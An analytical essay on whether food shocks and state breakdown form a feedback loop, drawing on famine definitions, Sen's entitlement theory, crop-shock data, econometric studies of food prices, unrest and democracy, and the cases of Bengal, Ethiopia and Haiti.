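# How food shocks and institutional breakdown reinforce each other

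## What would it mean for food shocks and institutional breakdown to feed each other?

Hunger and the failure of government often occur together, and each can cause the other. A ruined harvest reduces tax revenue just as people start asking the government for grain. A civil war keeps farmers off their fields, closes roads and frightens away traders who would have brought in food. When both effects occur in the same country, they can form a loop in which food shortages weaken the state and the weaker state leaves people with less food. Historians have looked for this loop in famines and the fall of dynasties, and economists have looked for it in statistics on prices and conflict. People who study global catastrophes also worry about it, since a nuclear winter would cut harvests in most countries at once.

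Food shocks and institutional breakdown do serious harm by feeding each other only if each strongly worsens the other, so the question is partly how strong the two effects are, and the terms need to be fairly exact. A *food shock* is a sudden, large fall in the food a population can get, through lost production, lost trade or a jump in prices. *Institutions* are the lasting rules and organisations that govern a society, such as tax offices, courts, markets, money, armies and ministries. They break down when they can no longer do their work, whether or not the rulers change.

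A government *falls* when somebody removes the rulers while the state's organisations keep working. A state *collapses* when the centre loses control over force, taxes and administration across much of the country, as happened in Somalia after 1991. Ó Gráda's *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (2010) describes a case of the milder event in Bengal, then a province of British India. Its coalition ministry lost office in March 1943, with famine approaching, and a Muslim League ministry took over. The police and civil service carried on, and that August they sent 2,850 officers to inspect some 250,000 homes and businesses around Calcutta for hidden rice in two days. Bengal had a famine even though it had kept a good deal of *state capacity*, meaning the ability to raise revenue, move goods, gather information and carry out decisions.

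### Famine, loosely and officially

Historians generally mean by *famine* mass death from hunger and from the diseases that come with it. Aid agencies need something they can measure, and the usual yardstick is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale of hunger that runs from phase 1 to phase 5. The IPC (2024) puts an area in famine when it meets three conditions together:

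- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. For children the line is four in 10,000, as the World Food Programme's chief economist, Arif Husain, explained to UN News (2024).

Two in 10,000 sounds small. Kept up for a year, it would kill about 7 per cent of the population.

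A single household can be in phase 5 while its district is not in famine, because too few of its neighbours are in the same state or because deaths have not yet reached the famine threshold. The official label therefore comes late, and the IPC warns that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine. The label is also rare. Between 2011 and 2024 the IPC confirmed four famines, one in Somalia, two in South Sudan and one in Sudan. In August 2025 its review committee also classified Gaza Governorate as in famine. According to de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey in *Rethinking current famine classification*, the IPC retracted that finding in December. They object to a single death threshold for every population, and the objection has some force. Where the normal death rate is 7 per 1,000 a year, deaths would have to rise about tenfold to reach two per 10,000 a day, and a population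 can stop paying taxes or start to riot long before that.

### Food that does not exist and food that people cannot get

People can starve in a place that has enough food. The economist Amartya Sen built his account of famine on this point. His book *Poverty and Famines* opens by describing starvation as a matter of "some people not having enough food to eat", with an overall shortage as only one possible cause (quoted in Joshi's 1981 review, *Enough to eat*). *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (Sen, 1981) argues that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per head.

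Sen (1985), in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, defined a person's *entitlement* as the set of alternative bundles of goods that the person can acquire through the legal channels open to someone in that position. The set depends on what the person owns (land, cattle, the ability to work) and on the terms on which they can turn it into other goods by producing or trading. Someone starves when no bundle in the set contains enough food. Illness, the loss of land, a lost job or a rise in prices can cause this even when the food supply has not fallen.

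A peasant who eats rice from the family plot depends mainly on that plot. A wage labourer has to exchange work for money and then money for rice, and either exchange can fail. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost 10 rupees in November 1942 and reached 40 on the black market in the second half of 1943. A labourer whose wage had not risen could then buy a quarter as much. The Bengal famine also hurt fishermen, who lived by selling fish and buying grain, a cheaper source of calories, because the price of fish fell relative to the price of rice.

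Sen found that food per head had fallen in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, before the famines of the early 1970s. He found no significant decline in Bengal in 1943, Ethiopia in 1973 or Bangladesh in 1974. In 1973 food even moved out of the starving Ethiopian province of Wollo, because buyers elsewhere had money and people in Wollo did not.

Some of the hardest criticism of this account concerns Bengal. Sen held that the province had enough rice and that wartime speculation kept it off the market. Ó Gráda checked newspapers and official correspondence and found little evidence of hoards. Searches in Calcutta found almost nothing that officials would call a hoard, and of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, only 43 concerned rice. After a good harvest at the end of the year, prices fell less than they would have if traders had been holding large hidden stocks.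 He concludes that the shortfall was real, though its size can no longer be determined, and that Bengal could have managed it in peacetime. In 1943, however, neighbouring provinces were holding on to their grain, and the war cabinet in London would not divert ships to bring in food.

That seems right about the hoards, but Ó Gráda's regional figures still support much of Sen's point. The west of Bengal lost the greatest share of its crop, yet nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, which normally had to bring in rice and where black-market prices rose highest. Across 24 districts, the size of the crop loss explained little of where mortality rose. So food availability fell, but something other than the harvest determined who died as a result.

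Sen counted only legal ways of getting food, and he admitted that this leaves out looting. The restriction turns out to be informative here, because it shows how far entitlements consist of institutions. A wage, a land title, a ration card or a banknote will get a person fed only while employers, courts, ministries and the currency function. (His better-known claim, that famines are unlikely in democracies, concerns how governments respond to hunger.)

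### How large food shocks get

The best figures on how far harvests fall short come from Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The largest crop production shocks*. They used United Nations crop data for 197 countries from 1961 to 2023 and totaled the calories in each country's main crops. They estimated each year's expected harvest by fitting a smooth curve through that year and the seven years on either side. A shock is the percentage by which the actual harvest fell below the curve, counted only if the harvest was also smaller than the year before. They then identified each country's worst year.

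The average loss in those worst years was 29 per cent. Botswana lost 80 per cent and Zimbabwe, in 1992, lost 70 per cent, while countries in Asia and central Europe typically lost between 5 and 15 per cent. The worst year for the world as a whole was 1988, with a loss of just over 5.5 per cent. Drought that year cut the crop of the United States, which grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories, by 29 per cent, and that loss alone accounts for roughly the entire global shortfall. In most years, good harvests in some regions offset bad ones in others, and the global total barely changes.

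The team also assigned each shock a main cause. They used a language model to find documents about a crisis in that country in the same year or the year before, and checked the documents by hand.

| Main cause of a country's worst shock | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Climate, mostly drought | 32% |
| Mismanagement | 30% |
| Storms, earthquakes and similar hazards | 29% |
| Conflict | 27% |
| Economic crisis | 21% |
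| Policy | 21% |

The second half of the feedback loop, in which failing institutions reduce food production, appears in harvest data as shocks attributed to conflict, mismanagement, economic crisis or bad policy. On average these do somewhat less damage than drought, although the worst conflict losses exceed 70 per cent. However, each shock is assigned only one cause, so a drought made worse by a currency crisis is recorded as climate. If a drought one year leads to mismanagement and another failed harvest the next, the dataset records two separate events. Because it omits the links that would make up a feedback, it is much better evidence for the size of the initial shock than for any later effects.

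They also measure harvests rather than what people eat. South Sudan's worst crop shock in the period was only 8.3 per cent, in 2017, the year of an official famine in Unity State. Nearly 80,000 people there were in phase 5 after three years of civil war. The United States lost more than three times that share of its crop in 1988 and had no famine.

### The circle as arithmetic

Hunger cuts tax revenue, because people with nothing to sell have nothing to tax, while raising the cost of relief. It also discredits rulers and helps rebels recruit. Institutional breakdown, in turn, stops planting, transport, trade, the payment of wages and the delivery of relief. The IPC's account of what drives famines adds a smaller mechanism, in which conflict keeps people from gathering the wild foods they would otherwise fall back on.

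How much these links add to the first shock depends on their strength, and a little algebra makes this clearer than words can. Let *F* be the share of normal food supply that a country loses, in per cent, and *I* the damage to its institutions on a scale from 0 to 100. An outside event such as a drought takes away *s*. Then

F = s + bI

I = aF

Here *a* is the institutional damage that each point of lost food causes, and *b* is the food lost for each point of institutional damage. Putting the second line into the first gives F = s + abF, and therefore

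F = s / (1 − ab)

The product *ab* is the *loop strength*: the share of the original shock that comes back after one trip round the circle.

Suppose a drought takes 10 per cent of the food, with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.4, so that *ab* is 0.2. The first trip round the loop adds 2 points, the next 0.4 and the next 0.08, and the total loss settles at 12.5 per cent, so the feedback hardly matters. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, *ab* is 0.81, and the same drought adds 8.1 points on the first trip, then about 6.6, then 5.3, until the total reaches about 53 per cent. When the loop strength *ab* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink, and the damage grows until something outside the equations limits it.

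These numbers are invented to illustrate the logic, not to estimate anything, but two points hold whatever the numbers. First, because *a* and *b* multiply, strong evidence for one half of the loop proves little by itself. Hunger might regularly wreck tax offices and ministries, but if farmers kept planting and traders kept selling regardless, *b* would be close to zero and the loop would add almost nothing. Second, the total loss is far more sensitive to loop strength when the loop is already strong. Raising *ab* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the loss from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.91 increases the loss from 53 to 111 per cent, which is impossible because it exceeds the entire food supply.

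Real effects are also not proportional to the size of the shock. Food stocks absorb the first part of a loss, so a modest shock may do institutions no harm. According to figures that Jehn and colleagues cite, the world's stocks would last just under a year if production stopped, and Africa's about six months. Damage also has a limit, because a tax office that has stopped collecting has no more revenue to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that institutions suffer no damage until food loss passes 20 per cent, that each further point of loss does 2 points of damage up to a maximum of 100, and that each point of damage adds 0.6 points of food loss. A shock of 19 per cent would then cause no further loss, while a shock of 21 per cent would set off a spiral that ends with 81 per cent of food lost. In a system like that, we could learn very little from the average effect of ordinary bad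 harvests about a shock just beyond the range anyone had observed.

The equations also leave out time. Much of the food that breakdown destroys is next season's crop, so one cycle can take a year, which is long enough for aid, imports or better weather to arrive. In a 2023 blog post adapting work by Charalampopoulos and Droulia, Jehn, the crop study's first author, described a related spiral in which famine kills workers, fewer workers grow and move less food, and the shortage deepens. In his account, the spiral ends either when food comes in from elsewhere or when population and production settle at a new and usually much lower level. Deaths also leave fewer people to feed, which weakens the spiral, so any estimate of the loop's strength would have to subtract that effect.

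### A diagram of the links

The most thorough attempt to map these connections is a causal diagram that Richards, Lupton and Allwood published in 2021. To find out what evidence supports a path from climate change through food insecurity to societal collapse, they screened about 3,000 publications and kept 41, nearly all of them journal articles that analysed data on the period since 1990. They drew a small diagram of each study's causal claims, then merged the 41 diagrams, which held about 950 variables and 1,150 links, into one with 39 variables and 105 links. The thickness of a line shows how many studies examined that link, and its colour shows their methods. Where studies disagreed about a relationship, the diagram shows the version that the most studies supported.

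Their software counted about 32,000 feedback loops in the result. This count does not measure danger, because the diagram records only whether two things move in the same or opposite directions, not how large the effects are. It therefore gives no value of *a* or *b* in the equations above for any of the loops.

The search also had to use stand-ins for collapse, because the researchers knew of no collapse since 1990 that matched the historical definition. They chose three signs of population loss: starvation deaths (9 studies), conflict deaths (20) and emigration (12). They left signs of institutional breakdown (the loss of social norms, political structures and economic value) for later work. Institutions appear in the diagram only where a study of deaths or migration happened to mention them. A thin line between hunger and political instability may therefore mean only that the search did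 not look for studies of that link.

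## Do rising food prices cause unrest?

Researchers have studied how food affects political disorder mostly through prices. Statistical offices publish food prices every month, whereas hunger surveys are rare and late, and a price rise can hurt people in a city even when the surrounding countryside has just had a good harvest. Researchers usually try to explain protest, rioting or civil war. People can protest in a country whose courts and tax offices work well, so most of this evidence bears on institutional breakdown only indirectly.

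### A price at which riots start

*The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East* (Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam, 2011), written during the Arab Spring uprisings, makes the boldest claim about food prices and riots. It concludes that riots become likely once the Food Price Index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) passes 210. The index tracks the international prices of cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy products and sugar. Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam compared it with the dates of riots in news reports. The index peaked in 2008, a year with more than 60 food riots in 30 countries, and again in early 2011 as the uprisings spread. They calculated that riots would cluster this way by chance less than once in ten million tries.

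They argue that poor people in a country that imports its food depend on the government to keep food affordable, and tolerate a harsh government as long as it does. When it fails, even because of foreign markets, they have little left to lose, and any incident can set off mass protests over many grievances. The team warned the US government about this on 13 December 2010. Four days later Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire, and the first of the uprisings began.

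The statistics are weaker than they look. Lagi and colleagues chose the threshold of 210 by looking at the same riots they then used to test it, and the one-in-ten-million figure treats riots in the same year as separate events, although they probably share many causes. When the team counted the whole Arab Spring as one event, the probability that it fell in a period of high prices by chance was just below 6 per cent. Five of the riots they plotted happened below the threshold. They attributed three to local causes, such as floods in India, and described the other two as early effects of rising prices. Each explanation may be right, but allowing so many exceptions makes the threshold hard to refute.

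Prices since 2011 make a better test, but only once they and the old figure of 210 are on the same scale. In July 2020 the FAO moved the base period of the index (the years whose average counts as 100) from 2002–2004 to 2014–2016, according to Reuters' *World food price index rises in June, first increase in 2020* (2020). On the new scale the index averaged 59.1 over 2002–2004, so the old 210 becomes about 124. The conversion is rough, because the FAO also changed the weights in the basket and the range of prices it covers.

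Lagi and colleagues extended the upward trend in food prices and expected it to cross the threshold for unrest in 2012 or 2013, even without another spike, bringing persistent unrest. The trend did not continue. On the new scale, the index averaged 122.8 in 2012 and 120.1 in 2013, then fell to 93.1 by 2015.

In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the index peaked at 160.3, nearly 30 per cent above the line of 124. Humphreys and Ubilava (2025), in *Prices and Protests*, count 2022 among the recent periods when high food prices and unrest coincided, which gives the claim some support. The index then fell and stayed close to the line for about three years, averaging 124.5 in 2023, 122.0 in 2024 and 127.2 in 2025. It reached an almost four-year high in August 2026, as Bhowmik (2026) reported in *"Risk premium" building in food as prices highest since 2022*, and much of the rise was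 due to disrupted shipping. The FAO put the index at 136.0 in September and 132.0 in November. If riots broke out whenever the index passed 124, they should have died down in 2024 and come back in 2025. But the averages for those two years differ by only about five points, and the conversion from the old scale could be wrong by that much, so the rule gives no clear prediction for them. With the index at 132 to 136, the rule implies that riots should have been likely throughout the autumn of 2026.

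Part of the claim holds once the index is adjusted for inflation. In constant prices it averaged 114.5 in 2008, 118.7 in 2011 and 123.1 in 2022, but only 109.6 in 2025. The adjusted index therefore shows the peaks the claim depends on, though 2021, at 115.0, was also above 2008. With the 2025 adjustment, September 2026 would be about 117, or slightly less if inflation has continued. That is near the threshold, where the rule gives no clear prediction.

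### Why a plain correlation misleads

Even a perfect correlation between food prices and riots would not show which caused which. Fighting disrupts farms and markets, which raises food prices. Anyone who compares prices with unrest in a country at war will therefore mistake some of the effect of unrest on prices for an effect of prices on unrest, so in the notation of the previous section, *b* biases the estimate of *a*.

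A third factor can drive both food prices and unrest. In January 2012 the Nigerian government removed its fuel subsidy. Fuel prices jumped, food prices followed, and tens of thousands of people protested. In a dataset containing only food prices and protests, this would look like a food riot. Todd Smith, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, gives this example in *New Research*, a summary of a study of African cities, along with several other objections to the 2011 claim. Reporters who see a riot while the FAO index is high tend to call it a food riot, partly because the label helps readers abroad understand a local event. There is also no agreed definition that would correct them, as a World Bank guide to food riots points out. When Smith compared the FAO index with a database of all kinds of unrest in Africa, he found no apparent relationship.

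That may be because people buy food at local prices, not at the index price. In East Africa, a 1 per cent rise in the world price of maize raises the local price by 0.42 per cent on average, ranging from 0.22 per cent in Kenya to 0.82 per cent in Ethiopia, according to earlier work that Humphreys and Ubilava review. In Burkina Faso, Niger and Zambia, the effect is indistinguishable from zero. Where local prices do follow world prices, they may take months to do so.

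Researchers usually separate cause from effect with an *instrumental variable*, an outside event that changes the price of food but has no other connection with unrest in the country under study. They first estimate how much the event moves the local price, then check whether unrest rises and falls with that part of the price's movement. Suppose droughts in the American Midwest raise the price of maize in Nairobi by 10 per cent, and Nairobi has 4 per cent more protests in the months after such droughts. Dividing 4 by 10 gives 0.4 per cent more protests for each 1 per cent rise in the price. Protests in Nairobi cannot cause a drought in Iowa, so this result cannot be due to protests raising prices.

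The division is valid only if the drought affects Nairobi's protests solely through food prices. No test can fully settle whether it does, so most disputes about these studies are about this assumption. The result also applies only to the kind of price rise that the instrument produces, which here is an increase from abroad while Kenya's own harvest is intact.

### What happens in cities

In *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest*, Bellemare (2015) found that higher food prices led to more unrest, but greater volatility, meaning larger price swings in either direction, did not. The study used monthly worldwide data for 1990 to 2011, with natural disasters such as storms, volcanic eruptions and wildfires as the instrument. Disasters disrupt the food supply and, according to an argument in New Security Beat, presumably affect unrest only through food prices. That assumption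 is open to doubt, since a flood can also anger people by destroying their homes or showing how badly the government handles relief. Because the data have only one figure a month for the whole world, the study also cannot show where the unrest came from.

In *Feeding unrest*, Smith (2014) used monthly consumer food prices, mostly from capitals and other cities, for each of 47 African countries, and measured how far each month's change departed from the country's long-run average. The study measured unrest with a University of Texas database of more than 10,000 demonstrations, strikes, riots, coups and communal clashes between 1990 and 2012, recording whether a country's cities had any such event in a given month. Counting every type of event avoids having to decide which riots are about food. The two instruments for food price changes were world prices of rice, maize and wheat, adjusted for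 how much grain each country imports or exports, and rainfall over the previous nine months compared with normal.

A monthly rise in food prices one standard deviation above the usual change raised the odds of unrest in that month by 75 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for a national election. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A 10 per cent chance of unrest would rise to about 16 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent. The effect was strongest for spontaneous violent riots, smaller for organised events and close to zero for strikes. This pattern fits people reacting to that week's market prices.

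Smith's study is the most persuasive of those that find that rising food prices increase unrest, because it uses local prices and does not depend on which events reporters call food riots. However, its instruments, rainfall and world grain prices, may affect unrest in other ways. Poor rain raises food prices in cities, but it also ruins farmers, some of whom may move to the city and join the unrest. World grain prices tend to rise with oil prices, and fuel prices alone can cause protests, as they did in Nigeria in 2012.

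Rising food prices are linked to unrest in some political systems but not others. Hendrix and Haggard (2015), in *Global food prices, regime type, and urban unrest in the developing world*, followed 55 major cities in 49 African and Asian countries from 1961 to 2010. When world food prices were high, urban unrest increased in democracies and, to a lesser degree, in hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule. Hendrix and Haggard found no relationship in autocracies.

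They offer two reasons. First, autocrats tend to hold urban food prices down because they fear the city more than the countryside. City people can riot, while farmers without a vote have few ways to complain. Democracies have to win rural votes, and in the data their policies did favour farmers more, at the expense of city consumers. Second, protest is dangerous under a repressive government. Hendrix (2015), in *In Food Riots, Researchers Find a Divide Between Democracies and Autocracies*, contrasts North Korea, where as many as a million people may have died of famine in the 1990s without a demonstration in Pyongyang, with India, where fairly small price rises routinely lead to mass protest. Protest is part of how Indian politics works, and the lack of protest in North Korea did not show that its ministries were coping. The number of protests is therefore a poor measure of hunger, and perhaps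 a worse one of damage to institutions.

The Arab Spring looks like an exception to the finding that autocracies are immune to unrest over food prices. In Good Authority's *Where and why food prices lead to social upheaval* (2015), Hendrix and Haggard argue that those governments had promised cheap bread for decades and so taught citizens to judge them by its price, which a country that imports its grain cannot control. An Egyptian attempt to cut food subsidies in 1977 had already led to deadly riots. Their explanation is plausible, but their data stop in 2010, just before most of the uprisings, so they did not test the finding against its largest apparent counterexample. Counts of protests also miss the loss a government takes in its own budget when it holds the price of bread steady while the price of wheat doubles.

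### Farmers who gain

Higher maize prices hurt people who buy maize but help those who sell it. In much of Africa, sellers are a large part of the population and live where civil wars are often fought. Higher prices can discourage them from fighting by raising what economists call the *opportunity cost*, because someone with a profitable crop to harvest gives up more by joining a rebel group. Higher prices can also encourage conflict by making crops more worth stealing, a mechanism the literature calls *rapacity*.

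Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke compared how food prices affect conflict in areas that grow food and areas that only consume it in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (2020). They summarise the paper in *Food fights*, an article for the International Growth Centre. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and used maps of where each crop is grown and eaten. They relied on world prices because African wars hardly affect them, as the continent grows less than 6 per cent of the world's cereals. When food prices rose by one standard deviation, battles for lasting control of land became 17 per cent less common in food-growing areas and 9 per cent more common in populated areas that grew no food.

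Looting, raiding and theft rose in both kinds of area. Even in farming districts, some people live on wages, and expensive food causes them hardship and gives them a reason to steal. In surveys, commercial farmers who grew food crops reported more theft and assault after a price spike. Farmers who grew cotton or coffee did not report more after a similar spike in the price of their own crops, which has little effect on what their neighbours can eat. This contrast is good evidence that high food prices motivate theft, because a general rise in crime or disorder should have affected both groups of farmers.

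Humphreys and Ubilava found a similar split for protests and riots, which Smith had also studied. They took monthly prices from 34 maize markets in 11 African countries between April 2009 and March 2024, counted the incidents within 100 kilometres of each market, and used the American export price of maize as an instrument for local prices. Where a larger share of the surrounding land grew maize, a price rise reduced unrest. The reduction was smaller, and in some places became an increase, where the area was ethnically mixed and the groups differed in how much they farmed, because one group's gain there is visibly another's loss. These markets cover only 5 to 10 per cent of the unrest recorded in Africa over the period, so the result does not overturn Smith's, but it shows that a national average can hide opposite effects a few hundred kilometres apart.

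Civil war matters most for the loop because it can destroy tax offices, courts and roads, which riots seldom do. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) pooled the natural experiments on prices and conflict and concluded that higher crop prices reduce fighting in the regions that grow the crops. The start of civil wars seemed to be an exception, because the one study of it in their collection had found little effect. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed that study's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and argues that the exception comes from how its price index was built.

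World prices are the same for every country, so researchers construct a separate index for each one, weighting the price of each commodity by its share in the country's exports:

log P = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + …

Here *p* is the world price of a commodity and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The earlier study based the weights on average export shares from two to four years before, so they changed over time, while Ciccone held them fixed.

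Suppose a country earns half its export income from coffee and half from cotton, and that coffee stands at 200 and cotton at 50, where 100 is the price in some starting year. A geometric price index weighted by these shares is 100. Now armed groups drive farmers off the coffee estates, and coffee's share falls to 30 per cent. Neither world price has moved, but the index with updated weights drops to about 76. The early stages of the war have produced a false price slump in the data, which is then supposed to explain the war. Using shares from earlier years does not solve this, because disorder often damages exports well before a conflict is deadly enough to count as a civil war (1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year). Changing quantities also add noise to the index, which tends to pull the estimated effect of prices towards zero.

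When the price index used fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation rise in a country's agricultural export prices, roughly 20 per cent over three years, lowered the risk that a civil war would start by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. This was a reduction of about 30 per cent from the average risk of 2.1 per cent a year. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the reduction was about 60 per cent. With shifting weights, the estimated reduction was less than half as large, and Ciccone could not distinguish it from zero.

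The argument for fixed weights is convincing because a price index should not change when no price does, but the estimates are less secure. A simpler fixed index, based only on each country's main agricultural export, showed no significant effect across all countries taken together over the whole period. Civil wars are also rare, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the estimates.

### Dear food and failed harvests

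Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in whose prices they measured and what kind of disorder they counted. Smith, and Hendrix and Haggard, looked at cities, where nearly everyone buys food, and found more protest and rioting. Ciccone looked at the prices of countries' exports, which include crops such as coffee as well as food, and at wars, which usually need recruits from the countryside. McGuirk and Burke found both effects in one dataset, one in places that grow food and the other in places that only consume it. A rise in world food prices can therefore bring protesters into a capital's streets and, in the same month, make it harder for rebels in a farming province to find recruits.

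These studies mostly examine price rises that came from abroad, because the instrumental variable method works best with them. A price rise that follows a failed harvest at home is a different kind of shock, as the invented figures below show for two families that each eat six sacks of maize a season. The farm family normally harvests ten sacks and sells four at $20 each. The city family earns $200 and buys all its maize.

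| | Farm family: money left after food | City family: money left after food |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | $80 | $80 |
| World price rises to $30, normal harvest | $120 | $20 |
| Local harvest halves, price rises to $30 | $30 short | $20 |

The two shocks affect the city family in the same way. The first makes the farm family 50% richer, but after the second it has five sacks and needs six, so it has nothing to sell. Farmhands who live by harvest work would also lose wages after the second shock, as Sen's account of entitlement implies. The price of maize is the same in the last two rows, so a study that looked only at prices would treat them as the same event.

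If high crop prices prevent wars mainly through opportunity cost, a failed harvest should make wars more likely, because it takes away the income that kept people farming. None of the price studies tests this directly. Ciccone's model treats price rises and falls symmetrically, so a 20 per cent fall in export prices would raise the yearly risk of civil war from about 2.1 to 2.7 per cent. The average country's worst harvest since 1961 fell 29 per cent short of expectations, a loss to farmers of roughly the same order as that price fall, though higher prices would offset some of it. Very roughly, then, a country with such a harvest would still have about a 97 per cent chance of avoiding a new civil war that year.

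## When does hunger bring down a government?

Most governments survive food riots. Lagi and colleagues counted riots in 30 countries in 2008, and most of those countries kept their rulers, though Haiti's senators dismissed the prime minister within days. Economists have studied what turns hardship into political change by comparing countries' political institutions before and after price rises and slumps, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

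### Price rises, droughts and democracy scores

Three of these studies use the Polity score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). It measures how openly a country chooses its rulers, how freely rivals can compete and how tightly other bodies constrain the head of government.

Arezki and Brückner (2011), in *Food Prices and Political Instability*, studied more than 120 countries between 1970 and 2007. In the 61 poorer ones, a rise in a country's food price index lowered its Polity score, a measure of democracy, and led to more demonstrations, riots and civil conflict. They found no such effects in richer countries. Even in the poorer countries, the effects were small. A rise of one standard deviation lowered the score by about 0.06 points and raised the chance of civil conflict by about half a percentage point, from an average of 25 per cent.

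Arezki and Brückner gave each country its own food price index, which weights each food by the country's net exports of it as a share of national income. If the price of wheat rises by 20 per cent, the index goes up by about 0.4 per cent, or one standard deviation, in a country whose net wheat exports are worth 2 per cent of its income, and goes down by the same amount in a country whose net wheat imports are worth 2 per cent. Taken literally, the estimates imply that expensive wheat slightly damages political institutions in the exporting country and slightly improves them in the importing one. The paper's general conclusion, that expensive food harms politics in the world's poorest countries, therefore does not follow for the many that import their food.

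The rest of the results fit this reading. When the index rose, income per head, investment and government spending rose too, while private consumption fell and inequality widened. That looks like an export boom whose gains reached few people. (The tables also list about 44 observations per country, although the stated period has only 38 years, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall to study how falls in income affected democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004, across 955 country-years. Ten per cent less rain cut income per head by about 0.8 per cent. A year later the Polity score was 0.15 points higher, and the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy had risen by 1.25 percentage points, from an average of 3.6 per cent. The effect appeared only in countries where farming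 made up a large share of the economy, as expected if drought affects politics through farm income.

In *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, Burke and Leigh (2010) found much the same in a wider sample of 154 countries from 1963 to 2007, using rainfall, temperature and commodity prices as instruments for growth. Their main estimates rest on 2,897 country-years, of which 118, or about 4 per cent, saw a move towards democracy. Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010) summarises their finding that a recession that takes 6 percentage points off an autocracy's growth raises the chance of major democratic reform the following year by 8 percentage points.

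The findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. In all three, bad news for national income goes with more democracy and good news with less. The findings on violence do conflict. Ciccone's 2025 reanalysis linked higher agricultural export prices to fewer new civil wars, and an earlier paper by Brückner and Ciccone found a lower risk of civil war in sub-Saharan Africa when an export price index that also covered minerals rose. But Arezki and Brückner found more conflict when their food index rose. They counted continuing conflicts as well as new ones, and included those with as few as 25 battle deaths. This may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

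Why would a slump help democracy? Burke and Leigh set out a small model in which a citizen compares what protest might win with what it costs:

gain from protest = p × (value of new rights) − (1 − p) × (cost of protesting in vain)

Here *p* is the chance that the ruler gives way. Suppose *p* is 0.2, new rights are worth 30 to a citizen, and a failed protest would lose the citizen 10. The expected gain from protesting is 6 − 8 = −2, so the citizen stays at home. In a slump there is less paid work to miss, so the loss falls to 5, the expected gain becomes 6 − 4 = 2, and the citizen protests. Brückner and Ciccone rely on a related theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A ruler could offer cheap bread, but everyone knows the offer may lapse once the rains return and people again have more to lose by protesting. Crowds therefore hold out for changes that are harder to undo, such as elections.

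The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Both pairs of researchers found almost no link between growth and democratic change without instruments. Using instruments, Brückner and Ciccone estimate that a recession adds 23.5 percentage points to the chance of a transition to democracy, more than six times the average chance. They suggest reasons for the gap, including poor income data, but also note that drought sends young men from the countryside to the cities, where protest is easier to organise. If this matters much, their method attributes to lost income an effect partly caused by migration. Burke and Leigh found a clear effect from slumps caused by weather and none from slumps caused by export prices, but their price instrument was too weak to settle the point.

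None of this measures whether a tax office still collects or a ministry still pays its staff. The Polity score can even rise when a state collapses. A country whose government loses control of half its territory receives a zero, so an autocracy that falls apart from −7 appears to gain seven points. Brückner and Ciccone's result became stronger when they dropped such years, so it describes states that held together. They also found no statistically significant effect of rainfall on government spending. This is one of the few direct tests of whether ordinary droughts leave governments short of money, and it suggests that in Africa in those years they usually did not.

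### Ethiopia: a famine the emperor hid

In 1972 drought hit Wollo, a province in northern Ethiopia, where people had already lost their usual defences against it. Cotton plantations along the Awash river had taken the pasture that Afar herders relied on in dry years. Landlords with armed guards kept collecting rent, often in grain, from tenants whose crops had failed. The better-supported estimates range from 40,000 to 80,000 deaths. *Ethiopia, 1973-1974*, a history on a Harvard University site, gives nearly 200,000 for Wollo and neighbouring Tigray, but the usual source for a toll that high probably overstated how many people the famine reached.

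Emperor Haile Selassie's government knew about the famine and kept quiet. When UNICEF documented it in July 1973, a vice-minister replied that foreign aid was not worth the embarrassment. According to the Harvard history, aid organisations that wanted to stay on good terms with the government also ignored the reports. In October 1973 the British journalist Jonathan Dimbleby exposed the famine on television.

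Students and the middle classes in Addis Ababa took up the famine as proof that the old order was rotten, though the starving themselves did not march on the city. The protesters had other complaints too, as the 1973 oil shock had raised the price of fuel, food and imported goods. Early in 1974 soldiers mutinied over pay and conditions, taxi drivers struck over petrol prices, and teachers also went on strike. Over the summer a committee of officers known as the Derg arrested the emperor's ministers one after another. On the evening of 11 September it broadcast Dimbleby's film, recut with scenes of royal feasting, and the next day it deposed the emperor.

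Famines in 1958 and 1965–66 each killed tens of thousands of people in the same northern provinces, but neither threatened the emperor's rule. In the second, the news took 302 days to get from the interior ministry to the palace. When the emperor then asked for action, the ministry requested a list of the dead. By 1974 the army had turned against him, and the famine gave it a justification that was hard to answer. It seems that the mutinies made it possible to remove the emperor, while hunger helped to determine how he fell and how little sympathy he got.

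### Haiti: a prime minister in exchange for a president

Food prices in Haiti rose by 40 per cent in the year to April 2008, when most of its 8.5 million people lived on less than two dollars a day and depended on imported rice. Rioters looted food warehouses, and on 8 April a crowd stormed the National Palace to demand that President René Préval resign. Préval did not resign, but four days later the Senate dismissed Prime Minister Jacques-Édouard Alexis. The Los Angeles Times' *Haiti's prime minister fired amid food crisis* reported that six people, including a UN peacekeeper, died in more than a week of rioting.

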